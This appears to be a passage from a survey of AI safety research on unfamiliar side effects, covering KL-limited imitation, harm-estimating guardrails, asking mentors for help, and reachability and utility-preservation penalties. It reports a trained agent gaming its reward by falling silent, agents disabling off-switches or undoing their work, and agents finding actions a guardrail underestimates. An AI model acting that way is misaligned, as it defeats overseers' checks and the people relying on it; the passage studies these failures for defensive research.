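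### Staying close to an imitator

The 2020 paper also shows that, as β approaches 1, the agent probably never takes an action the mentor would never take, provided such actions are simple enough to recognise. Developers of language models pursue something similar by training a model for reward while penalising it for moving away from a *base policy*, which imitates human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why this can fail in unfamiliar situations.

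The usual penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each action, take the logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy, then average over the actions the new policy takes:

KL(new ‖ base) = Σ new(*a*) × ln [new(*a*) / base(*a*)]

Divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in *nats*. A policy that sometimes takes an action the base policy never takes has infinite divergence from the base policy, so no finite limit on divergence permits that action.

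Suppose an owner would never walk through a row of dominoes. If the base policy were the owner's own, the robot couldn't go through either. But the base policy is only an imitator of the owner, trained in homes without dominoes. The imitator assigns a probability of 99.9 per cent to the hypothesis that the owner would always go around and 0.1 per cent to the hypothesis that the owner would always go through, so its probability of going through is 0.001. A robot that always goes through diverges from the imitator by ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, which a limit of 10 nats permits.

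Checking the imitator against the owner would not reveal the problem, because the divergence in the other direction, from owner to imitator, is only about 0.001 nats. Training an imitator reduces the divergence in this direction, so an imitator can predict a person very well and still be a poor guide to what that person would never do.

More data doesn't necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator with a prior based on program length. For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event *E*, then predicts that they will pursue maximum reward. Since *E* has never happened, the data cannot separate the two hypotheses. The imitator must therefore give the switch some probability, which depends mainly on how many extra bits the program needs. If it needs 20, the probability is about one in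 a million, and the robot can pursue maximum reward after *E* with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, however safely the people in the data behaved.

This construction is the same as μ_E but has the opposite effect. The pessimistic agent takes a minimum over its hypotheses, so a disaster it can't rule out makes it more careful. The ordinary imitator takes an average, so if it can't rule out that people would do something, the robot gets partial permission to do it. Liu and colleagues' penalty was infinite where their reference policy never went, but a good Bayesian imitator can't rule out simple behaviour in a situation it has never encountered. The penalty for novel behaviour is therefore smallest where the data is least informative about it.

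As the training data grows, the simplest event that remains unprecedented becomes more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

### The teacher that stopped replying

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, using the Mixtral language model as the base policy. Mixtral also wrote the student's lines. After each line from the student, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the student sounded according to another model. An episode lasted 256 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The agent had a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode.

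With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student usually said nothing too, which counted as neutral and gave the agent a reward of 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more rewards in each episode. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty replies. By then silence was the obvious continuation of the conversation, so further empty replies used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent used most of its budget in the same way but couldn't stay silent as reliably.

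Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared pairs of transcripts. It chose the untrained base model's over the 20-nat agent's 88.7 per cent of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 84.7 per cent. When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the budget, the proportion of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. They conclude that developers should limit the total divergence over an episode instead of the average per token, since an agent can diverge once to switch to a simple pattern and then continue it with almost no further divergence.

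The experiment supports part of the theory. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers think it implausible that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student in even that share of real conversations. If they're right, the agent stayed close to the imitator while moving further from the people the imitator was imitating. But they didn't measure how often real teachers do this, Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator, and the conversation wasn't the kind of unprecedented event the theorem describes. Silence was probably the best way to earn reward, but the researchers note that this isn't why it was simple, so the experiment doesn't test their claim that reward-maximising policies tend to be simple.

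### Using the lowest plausible probability

The remedy they propose comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, who had adapted the pessimistic agent to imitation. Their imitator keeps several plausible hypotheses about a person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. In a simulated travel agency, it asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left.

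If the person's true policy is among the hypotheses kept, the minimum never exceeds the true probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that any policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is then within the same budget of the real person. In the domino example, the main hypothesis assigns zero probability to going through, so no budget permits it.

But taking the minimum can also rule out the detour. If the imitator keeps the hypothesis that the owner always goes through, the minimum probability of going around is zero as well, and the robot has to ask every time. It can take the detour only if the engineer lets it drop a hypothesis with a probability of 0.1 per cent. The setting that determines which hypotheses to drop therefore does the same job as β.

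Cohen and colleagues have not tested this remedy, because nobody knows how to approximate the imitator efficiently. Several neural networks might stand in for the set of hypotheses, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the networks could miss the same possibility. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits what a more capable agent could achieve.

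### Bounding the chance of harm

A separate program could apply the same caution to an agent that isn't pessimistic itself. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a *guardrail* that estimates how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. They compare this to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. Averaging the members' estimates could hide that member's warning, whereas the highest estimate can never be lower than the correct one.

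Suppose the guardrail has three theories about the dominoes and blocks any action with more than a 10 per cent chance of harm:

| Theory | Probability | Chance that going through does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1% |
| B | 0.06 | 2% |
| C | 0.04 | 90% |

The average chance of harm is 4.6 per cent, so a guardrail that averages lets the robot through. The cautious guardrail uses the highest chance of harm that any plausible theory gives. A theory is plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. B's probability is 0.0625 of that combined total (0.06/0.96), and C's is 0.04. With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps A and B and lets the robot through. With α = 0.03, it also keeps C and blocks the robot.

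Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the cautious estimate is never lower than the true chance of harm, at any step or for any action. This holds even if the agent's choices affect what data it receives. For example, with a prior of 0.01 on the true theory and δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.0005.

One experiment tested the guardrail on a game with ten levers. Each lever gave a random reward whose average depended on hidden information, and a reward above a certain threshold made the machine explode and ended the episode. Levers with high rewards were therefore dangerous. The results, from 10,000 episodes per setting, depended strongly on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected nearly everything, so explosions were rare and rewards were low. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened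 and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward.

There were 1,024 equally likely possibilities for the hidden information, so a 95 per cent guarantee would need α to be below about 0.00005. The agent could do very little at values that low. A lenient threshold was unsafe even when the agent knew each action's risk exactly. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, has a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one.

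The researchers say that some simple theories may classify harmless actions as harmful no matter how much data the guardrail collects, because the data never contradicts them. They suggest limiting this problem with a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design. They also worry that an agent might learn to find actions whose risk an imperfect guardrail underestimates.

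In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address the related worry that the predictor inside the guardrail might itself have goals and mislead people. They propose training it to approximate a Bayesian posterior without rewarding it for what happens after people use its predictions. Under assumptions about the training process, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions.

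Their guardrail compares the chance of harm from acting with the chance of harm from abstaining. It calculates the log-odds of harm for each, which is the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm, and abstains if the figure for acting is higher by more than a set amount. If going through the dominoes has a 4.6 per cent chance of doing harm and waiting has a 1 per cent chance, the difference is about 1.6. If a tap running on the other side raises the chance of harm from waiting to 5 per cent, the difference is slightly below zero and the robot may go through. This partly answers Massacci's objection that refusing to act isn't always safe.

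But the 2026 design uses the posterior's estimate of harm instead of the highest estimate among plausible theories. Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to that posterior and exclude harm from mistakes caused by a lack of data. If the data contains nothing relevant to dominoes, the predictor's estimate comes from its prior, and the guardrail will let the robot act whenever the prior assigns a low risk.

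## When forbidding the unfamiliar leaves nothing to do

In CoinRun, a video game that researchers use to test learning agents, a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on some and then play others it has never encountered. The coin earns 10 points. Hitting a monster or running out of time earns nothing, so an agent that refuses to move scores the same as one that dies.

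The main objection to default-deny is that in new surroundings, almost any plan may cause some novel effect, so an agent that forbids all such effects may have no plan left.

### How many plans remain

Suppose each step of a plan has a 1 per cent chance of causing a novel effect, independently of the other steps. A plan of *n* steps then avoids novel effects with probability 0.99ⁿ, so default-deny permits 37 per cent of 100-step plans and only 0.7 per cent of 500-step plans. If the agent can choose among 100 independent 500-step plans, the chance that default-deny permits at least one is about 48 per cent. The agent would need about 450 plans to raise this to 95 per cent.

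Novel effects are seldom independent, though. In a game level, they may come in patches, such as a stretch of unfamiliar ground. If each block of 50 steps has a 1 per cent chance of being entirely new and is otherwise entirely familiar, each step still has a 1 per cent chance of being new. But a 500-step plan now has only ten chances to include something new, so default-deny permits about 90 per cent of such plans.

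Correlation between plans lowers the chance that any of them is clear. If all 100 plans start with the same 100 steps, that chance falls from 48 to 31 per cent. If the new levels have an unfamiliar background that the agent counts as part of its situation, every step is new, no matter how many plans the agent has.

A detailed enough description always leads to this last case. An agent that tracks 50 yes-or-no features can distinguish about 10¹⁵ states, and a million steps of training cover at most one in a billion of them.

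An engineer can choose a coarser description so that fewer steps count as novel. If only one step in 1,000 does, default-deny permits 61 per cent of 500-step plans instead of 0.7 per cent. But a coarser description can hide harmful effects, as it hid the cat on the rug from the box-pushing robot.

### When doing nothing causes harm

An agent with no permitted plan can stay where it is, as Liampas's most cautious robots tended to do, or report that no safe policy exists, as Zhang and colleagues' robot can. Both responses are safe only if leaving things alone is safe, and Massacci raised the same objection to denying access.

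When a self-driving car meets something unfamiliar on a motorway at 30 metres per second, "doing nothing" could mean holding the steering and throttle as they are, letting go of both, or braking to a halt. If the car holds them, it leaves the road at the next bend, and if it stops in its lane, the traffic behind may hit it. Similarly, a surgical robot that stops at an unfamiliar blood vessel leaves the patient with an open wound.

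Applied consistently, default-deny might also forbid a self-driving car to stop on a motorway, because the car may never have done so in training. An engineer who exempts stopping from the rule is applying default-allow to stopping. A default-deny agent therefore needs a fallback action that someone has already approved, and it may not have one.

The fallback also has to work in every state the agent might reach. A parked car can safely stay parked, but it loses that option once it joins the motorway. If a treatment has ten steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of producing a novel effect, an agent that checks only the next step will abandon about 9 per cent of treatments partway through. Checking the whole plan before starting helps only with the novel effects the agent can predict.

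### Asking between attempts

The usual remedy is to let the agent ask. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) proposes a method called SABRE, which explicitly assumes a fallback policy known to take only safe actions. For a cleaning robot, this policy might be to stay still. In other settings, it might end the attempt early or hand control to an expert.

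The agent acts in episodes of *H* steps each. Between episodes, it can ask a person a yes-or-no question about whether an action is safe in a state it has already visited. It starts with a set of candidate safety rules, one of which must be correct, and discards any rule that conflicts with an answer. Apart from the fallback, it uses only policies that are safe under every remaining rule.

Suppose a cleaning robot is allowed to roll over cables up to some unknown thickness. Its owner has said that 2 millimetres is safe and 10 is not. Any limit in between fits these answers, so the robot avoids every cable thicker than 2 millimetres. If it could always ask about the middle of the remaining range, three answers would narrow that range from 8 millimetres to 1, and ten would narrow it to less than a hundredth of a millimetre. SABRE can ask only about cables the robot has come across, but each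 answer about a cable within the range still tends to rule out a good part of it.

In a simpler approach, the agent would pursue its ordinary reward, switch to the fallback whenever it reached an uncertain state, and ask about that state. Bennett and colleagues point out that such an agent does nothing deliberate to reduce its uncertainty, so it is hard to guarantee how fast it learns or to limit its questions. SABRE works as follows instead:

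1. List the policies that are safe under every remaining rule.
2. Among these, train a policy to reach states where the rules disagree about some action.
3. Run this policy for a batch of episodes and ask about the disputed actions in the states it visited.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then update the list of safe policies.
5. After *H* such rounds, train for the real reward, using only policies on the list.

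The agent needs *H* rounds because it must learn which first actions are safe before it can reach the states that follow and ask about the second action, and so on for each later step.

Bennett and colleagues prove that the agent never takes an unsafe action, even in training, and that it probably ends up performing within ε of the best safe policy. Apart from smaller logarithmic terms, the number of questions grows in proportion to *H*² × log(1/ε), while the number of episodes grows at least as fast as *H*⁴/ε. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore doubles the questions but multiplies the episodes by at least 100. These bounds require the environment and the set of candidate rules to be reasonably simple.

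SABRE was tested in a small artificial environment with four actions, five steps per episode and four kinds of path. One path was unsafe, one earned high rewards but revealed little about safety, one earned low rewards and revealed more, and the fallback path earned nothing. Over 7,000 episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions and asked about roughly 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it encountered. It earned negative rewards at first, while it explored the low-reward path, and reached a near-optimal policy only near the end. A standard learning algorithm that ignored safety reached a similar policy more directly but took many unsafe actions on the way.

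The result shows that an agent can start with very few permissions and still learn a good policy without causing an accident or asking many questions. But the researchers built the fallback into the environment and every episode started afresh, advantages that a car on a motorway doesn't have.

### Asking on the spot

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that gets only one attempt. They observe that an agent that can learn only by trying actions is in a hopeless position, because any untried action might lead to paradise or disaster. They therefore let the agent ask a mentor, at any step, to show what the mentor would do.

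A catastrophe here is any irreparable harm. At each step, the agent's action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of getting through all *T* steps without one. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The researchers want both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question to approach zero as *T* grows.

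They first prove that this is impossible in general. If the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, so in the worst case it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that its mentor would have avoided. This holds even when similar situations carry similar risks.

A numerical version of their construction has a million steps and a mentor who is always safe. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in the next. An agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. The average mistake has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe,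 but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

To escape this result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. Their other main assumption is *local generalisation*, meaning that what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as what the mentor would do now. The loss of safety is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations. If *L* is 0.02 and the situations are half a unit apart, copying the mentor's earlier action adds at most 1 percentage point to the risk.

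At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. With a small probability, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every candidate policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Choose a candidate policy, favouring those with more weight, and note the action it proposes.
3. Among the unfamiliar situations it has asked about, find the nearest in which the mentor took that same action.
4. If it is further away than a set threshold, ask the mentor what to do. Otherwise take the proposed action.

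This is a form of default-deny in which each answer permits one action in every situation within a threshold distance of the one the agent asked about. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the threshold limits how bad any single mistake can be. The threshold shrinks as *T* grows, so an agent that runs longer needs closer precedents.

Let *n* be the number of dimensions that describe a situation and *T* the number of steps in the run. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on regret falls as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1), and the bound on questions grows as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). With two dimensions, making the run 100,000 times longer divides the regret bound by ten and multiplies the question bound by about 32,000, so the bound on the share of steps with a question falls by about two-thirds.

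An agent that only avoids catastrophe may still achieve nothing. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to reward in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They compare the total rewards the agent and the mentor earn when each runs from the same start, so an agent that enters a bad state it can never leave falls further behind the mentor at every later step. Cohen and Hutter's performance guarantee instead compared the agent with its mentor from whatever situation the agent had reached.

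The extension requires no change to the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's total shortfall in safety over *T* steps is at most *R*, whatever the risks turn out to be, its total shortfall in reward is at most (*T* + 1) × *R*. If *R* is 0.01 over 10,000 steps and each step can earn up to 1 point, the agent loses at most about 100 points. An agent can lose reward by reaching worse states than the mentor or by acting worse in the states it reaches, and a small *R* limits both. The mentor thus supplies the useful moves that default-deny would otherwise rule out. But the agent learns only from the mentor's answers, not from rewards, so the method doesn't help it find a better policy than the mentor's.

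In this version, the bounds on total questions and total lost reward both grow as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Setting the constants to 1 and ignoring logarithms gives an idea of how slowly the agent becomes independent:

| Dimensions | Questions in a million steps | Steps until only 1% need a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 100 million |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

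The number of questions grows so fast because the agent needs a precedent near every situation it might meet. If a precedent must be within about a tenth of the range in each dimension, two dimensions take about 100 answers and ten take about 10 billion. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the share of questions barely falls when *n* is large. They expect giving the agent data in advance to help considerably, because it would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking. A mentor who has to answer half a million questions might also stop considering each one carefully.

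The theorems also require the agent to measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody knows how to build one. The agent must observe everything relevant. The mentor must be available at every step and answer before anything else happens. On the motorway, the car would travel 60 metres while a person took two seconds to respond. The 2024 paper suggests that if a high-stakes use has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent there at all.

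### Asking at the wrong moment

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses the game CoinRun to test whether a trained agent notices when it needs help. The agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then played levels where the coin was in a random position. It still ran to the right, often jumping over the coin, because going right and getting the coin had been the same thing in training.

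A second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, acted as the mentor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose that agent's next action. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared their success at different rates of asking.

The agent first asked for help when it was unsure what to do, as judged by one of five measures based on the probabilities it gave to its possible actions. One measure was the highest of these probabilities. With each measure, the agent performed better than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely, and no measure was significantly better than the others.

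But the agent usually asked for help at the wrong time. It ran past the coin without asking, reached the wall on the far right where the coin used to be, and only then asked repeatedly. If running past the coin had been an irreversible mistake, the help would have come too late.

The researchers set the thresholds using the training levels, so a threshold at the 20th percentile would have triggered a question on about 20 per cent of steps there. On the new levels, the agent asked on almost the same percentage of steps. This suggests that its measure of familiarity barely distinguished the new levels from the old ones.

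Trinh and colleagues then tried a separate anomaly detector, which learned what training levels look like and asked for help when an observation was too different. It worked better with the agent's internal representation than with the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. But an agent that asked for help at random did about as well as the better version of the detector, and significantly better than the five measures of uncertainty. The researchers suspect this is because asking at random gets the agent help early. An agent that asks on 20 per cent of steps has an 89 per cent chance of asking at least once in any ten steps.

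Two controllers were trained directly on the levels with moved coins to test how much the timing could improve. Such training would not be possible in most real uses. Each controller decided at every step whether the agent or the mentor should act. Both did far better than all the other methods and also beat the mentor playing alone.

| What the controller used | Asked when the coin was in view | Asked when it was not |
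|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| Agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The controller that received the raw image asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The other one ignored the coin and asked for help near ledges, where the coin often happened to be. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation probably doesn't include the coin, because the agent could earn every reward in training by running right. A default-deny rule that relied on this representation would never have treated the moved coin as new. This result comes from one game and one training method, but it is the kind of case in which an agent would lack the perfect detector that Plaut and colleagues assume.

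Late help is more useful when somebody can undo the mistake. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, consider robots that get stuck while learning, for example when an arm pushes an object off the table. Their algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, and asks for help if the robot enters one. In simulated control tasks, it needed less training and fewer interventions than existing methods. The method suits a laboratory where a person can put the object back.

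### Paying for help

Trinh and colleagues left the penalty for asking out of their agent's reward because it varies so much from one use to another. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) includes this penalty in a benchmark called YRC-Bench. At each step, a *coordination policy* decides whether a novice or an expert controls the novice's body. Each step under the expert's control reduces the reward by α times the expert's average reward per step, where the user chooses α between 0 and 1.

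For example, suppose the expert typically earns 10 points in 100 steps, or 0.1 per step. With α = 0.5, each step of help deducts 0.05 points, so a novice that succeeds with 20 steps of help ends up with 9 points. With α = 1, a novice that leaves the whole task to the expert scores zero on average. The benchmark scores each policy over a range of α values, so a policy that always asks or never asks can't do well across the whole range unless the novice hardly needs help.

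The novice masters its training tasks without ever working with an expert, then faces different tasks in which one is available. This makes it hard to choose a coordination policy in advance. Danesh and colleagues simulate the situation using only the training tasks. They train a weaker novice on a few of these tasks, use the original novice as its expert, and keep whichever coordination policy does best. To decide how weak the weaker novice should be, they still need a rough idea of how badly the original novice will do on the new tasks.

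Danesh and colleagues compared 23 ways of producing coordination policies in 19 environments, including grid worlds, video games and simulated robot manipulation, and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. No method was consistently the best, and all of them fell well short of a policy trained directly on the test tasks with the expert present. They attribute this shortfall to the simple kinds of policy the methods considered, having found that the rehearsal was not the cause.

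## Scaling the default by irreversibility and size

An agent using a graded default needs to know how hard a novel side effect would be to undo and how much it would change, but not whether anyone cares about it. For example, a robot that has never encountered a particular cardboard box may still know that it could put the box back where it was. If the robot tips a bottle of unknown liquid over a carpet, it probably can't put the liquid back.

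### Keeping a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) applies the idea to robots that explore unknown terrain. Most exploration methods assumed *ergodicity*, meaning that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other and so can recover from any mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't recover from a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allow only *δ-safe* policies, under which a robot recalled at an unpredictable moment can return to its starting state with probability at least δ.

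The robot has to estimate this probability without knowing exactly how its surroundings work. Knowing that a way back exists isn't enough. If one of two tunnels leads home and the other is a trap, and the robot can't tell them apart, it has only a 50 per cent chance of picking the way home.

Planning with an average model of the world doesn't work either. Suppose a door will lock behind the robot, and the robot's key has a 50 per cent chance of fitting. In the average model, each attempt to open the door succeeds half the time, so at least one of ten attempts will almost always succeed. In reality the key either fits or it doesn't, so the chance of getting back stays at 50 per cent however many times the robot tries.

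Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so their algorithm uses a stricter condition that ordinary planners can handle. It finds the best way home from every state, with deductions for uncertainty, and then explores as much as the condition allows. The stricter condition can rule out some δ-safe policies. In one small example, the algorithm estimated the chance of getting stuck at twice its true value.

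A simulated rover explored a map of a real area of Mars, 2 km by 1 km. It could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of up to only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
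| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no requirement soon got stuck in a crater and explored less than even the most cautious rover in the table. Among the cautious rovers, those allowed more risk explored more. A requirement of 100 per cent was impossible to meet. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later used less computation to give similar guarantees about returning.

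This kind of rule covers effects that nobody has labelled, because it refers only to the starting state. If a row of dominoes is standing at the start and the robot has no fingers to stand them up again, toppling them means it can't return to that state. But the rule also forbids making an omelette, however much the owner wants one, because the robot can't put the eggs back together. And once the robot has broken one vase, it already can't return to the starting state, so the rule gives it no reason to spare the others.

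### Counting the states still in reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, discuss both of these faults and replace the constraint with a penalty. They first define the reachability of a state *y* from a state *x*:

R(*x*; *y*) = the expected value of γᴺ under the policy that makes it highest

*N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y*. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. *Relative reachability* then compares the present state *s* with a baseline state *s*′:

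*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1 / number of states) × the sum over all states *x* of max(R(*s*′; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0)

The agent subtracts β × *d* from its ordinary reward, where the engineer chooses the multiplier β. A large enough reward can therefore outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs.

The paper's example has two vases and so four states, all of which the agent can reach while both vases are whole. If γ is 1, so that distance doesn't matter, the penalty is 1/2 for breaking one vase, which leaves two states in reach, and 3/4 for breaking both, which leaves one. Nobody has told the agent that vases matter. Breaking one carries a penalty because it puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, and toppling the dominoes carries a penalty for the same reason.

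The baseline determines which changes count. If it is the starting state, the agent is penalised for changes that other people make, so it may try to prevent them. If it is the state that would exist had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. Suppose an agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt that would have broken it. After collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt, because an intact vase differs from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action.

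In one of three small test grids, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route pushed the box permanently into a corner. With the relative reachability penalty, the agent took the longer route. A penalty based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline failed. Whichever way the agent pushed the box, it ended up on the far side and could not restore the exact starting position, so both routes received the maximum penalty.

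In the other grids, the researchers tested whether a penalty made the agent interfere with someone's sushi or put the rescued vase back on the belt. An agent with no penalty already did well in both, so only the box grid shows a penalty preventing damage. For each penalty and each grid, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a measure hidden from the agent, a score an engineer would not have for a novel effect.

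### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Relative reachability compares every pair of states. The grid with ten carpets that Zhang and colleagues' planner faced has 36,864 states, or about 1.4 billion pairs. *Attainable utility preservation* needs far fewer comparisons. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalise actions that change how well it could pursue them:

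adjusted reward = R(*s*, *a*) − λ × [sum of |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|] / [sum of Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)]

R is the ordinary reward, and Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could earn under auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the laundry robot has three auxiliary goals:

| Auxiliary goal | Value if it does nothing | Value if it topples the dominoes | Change |
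|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 2 |

The changes add up to 14 and the values for doing nothing add up to 40, so the penalty is 0.35λ. If the detour loses 4 points and has no penalty of its own, the robot takes it when λ is above about 11.

The goals can be random, as in the 2019 experiments, where each one assigned a random number to every state. A random goal that happens to favour states with a standing row of dominoes loses value when the row falls, so the agent incurs a penalty for toppling it even though nobody specified that the dominoes matter. In a version of the box test, five random goals were enough to keep the agent from pushing the box into the corner. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together.

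The penalty applies to gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue goals. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch, because doing so makes it better able to pursue almost any goal. But penalising gains also means that the robot is penalised for picking up a pot of gold, which would help with many goals. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this can get in the way of desirable changes.

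The method is graded because a change that the agent can quickly reverse can't affect its prospects much. Turner and colleagues (2020) prove that if the agent can get from one state to another and back within *k* steps each way, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no goal's value changes by more than (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.97, that limit is 1 for a change the agent can reverse in one step and about 8.75 for ten steps, while an irreversible change could affect a goal's value by up to 33.

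### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Wainwright and Eckersley, introduced a video game for testing side effects on a larger scale. The game is based on the Game of Life, so disturbing one cell can set off changes far away. Wainwright and Eckersley thought relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

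In 2020, Turner and colleagues applied attainable utility preservation there with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's view into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to earn that reward before training on its real task with the penalty.

The task reward ignored green cells. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have developed without the agent. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained by a standard algorithm without a penalty.

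| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Adding cells | 28% | Higher |
| Adding cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Adding cells, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing cells | About 75% | About the same |

A simpler agent, penalised for every cell that differed from its initial value, caused fewer side effects in the second and fourth tasks but earned less reward. In the third task, where cells changed by themselves, it usually earned nothing.

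These were strong results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells, but the researchers tested the agents on their training levels. With more levels, side effects tended to increase, though they stayed below those of the agent with no penalty. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, which surprised the researchers. When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving, so even a graded penalty can become default-deny.

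*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the auxiliary values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent works, with statistical guarantees on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Limiting the long-run rate is useful for an agent that makes many small decisions, but less reassuring if the first undesirable outcome is the loss of the only copy of something.

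### An illustrative rule

The following rule is a simplification for illustration, not a published method:

penalty = size × (1 − chance of undoing)

The agent may cause a novel effect if the gain to its task exceeds the penalty. Suppose the gain is 2 in each of these cases:

| Novel effect | Size | Chance of undoing | Penalty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an unknown box | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Permit |
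| Spilling an unknown liquid | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Permit |
| Deleting an unknown archive | 10 | 0 | 10 | Forbid |

Default-deny would forbid all three actions, even moving the box, which has almost no downside, while default-allow would permit all three, even deleting the archive. An agent following the rule avoids both errors without knowing what is in the box or the archive, provided that the rule's two numbers are right.

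### Guessing the chance of undoing

If the agent believes that a backup of the archive probably exists, and so raises its estimate of the chance that the deletion can be undone from 0 to 0.9, the penalty falls from 10 to 1 and it deletes the archive. It would do the same at any estimate above 0.8. But an agent that has never encountered this archive has never tried to restore it, and its training data may contain as little evidence about whether the deletion can be undone as about whether anyone minds.

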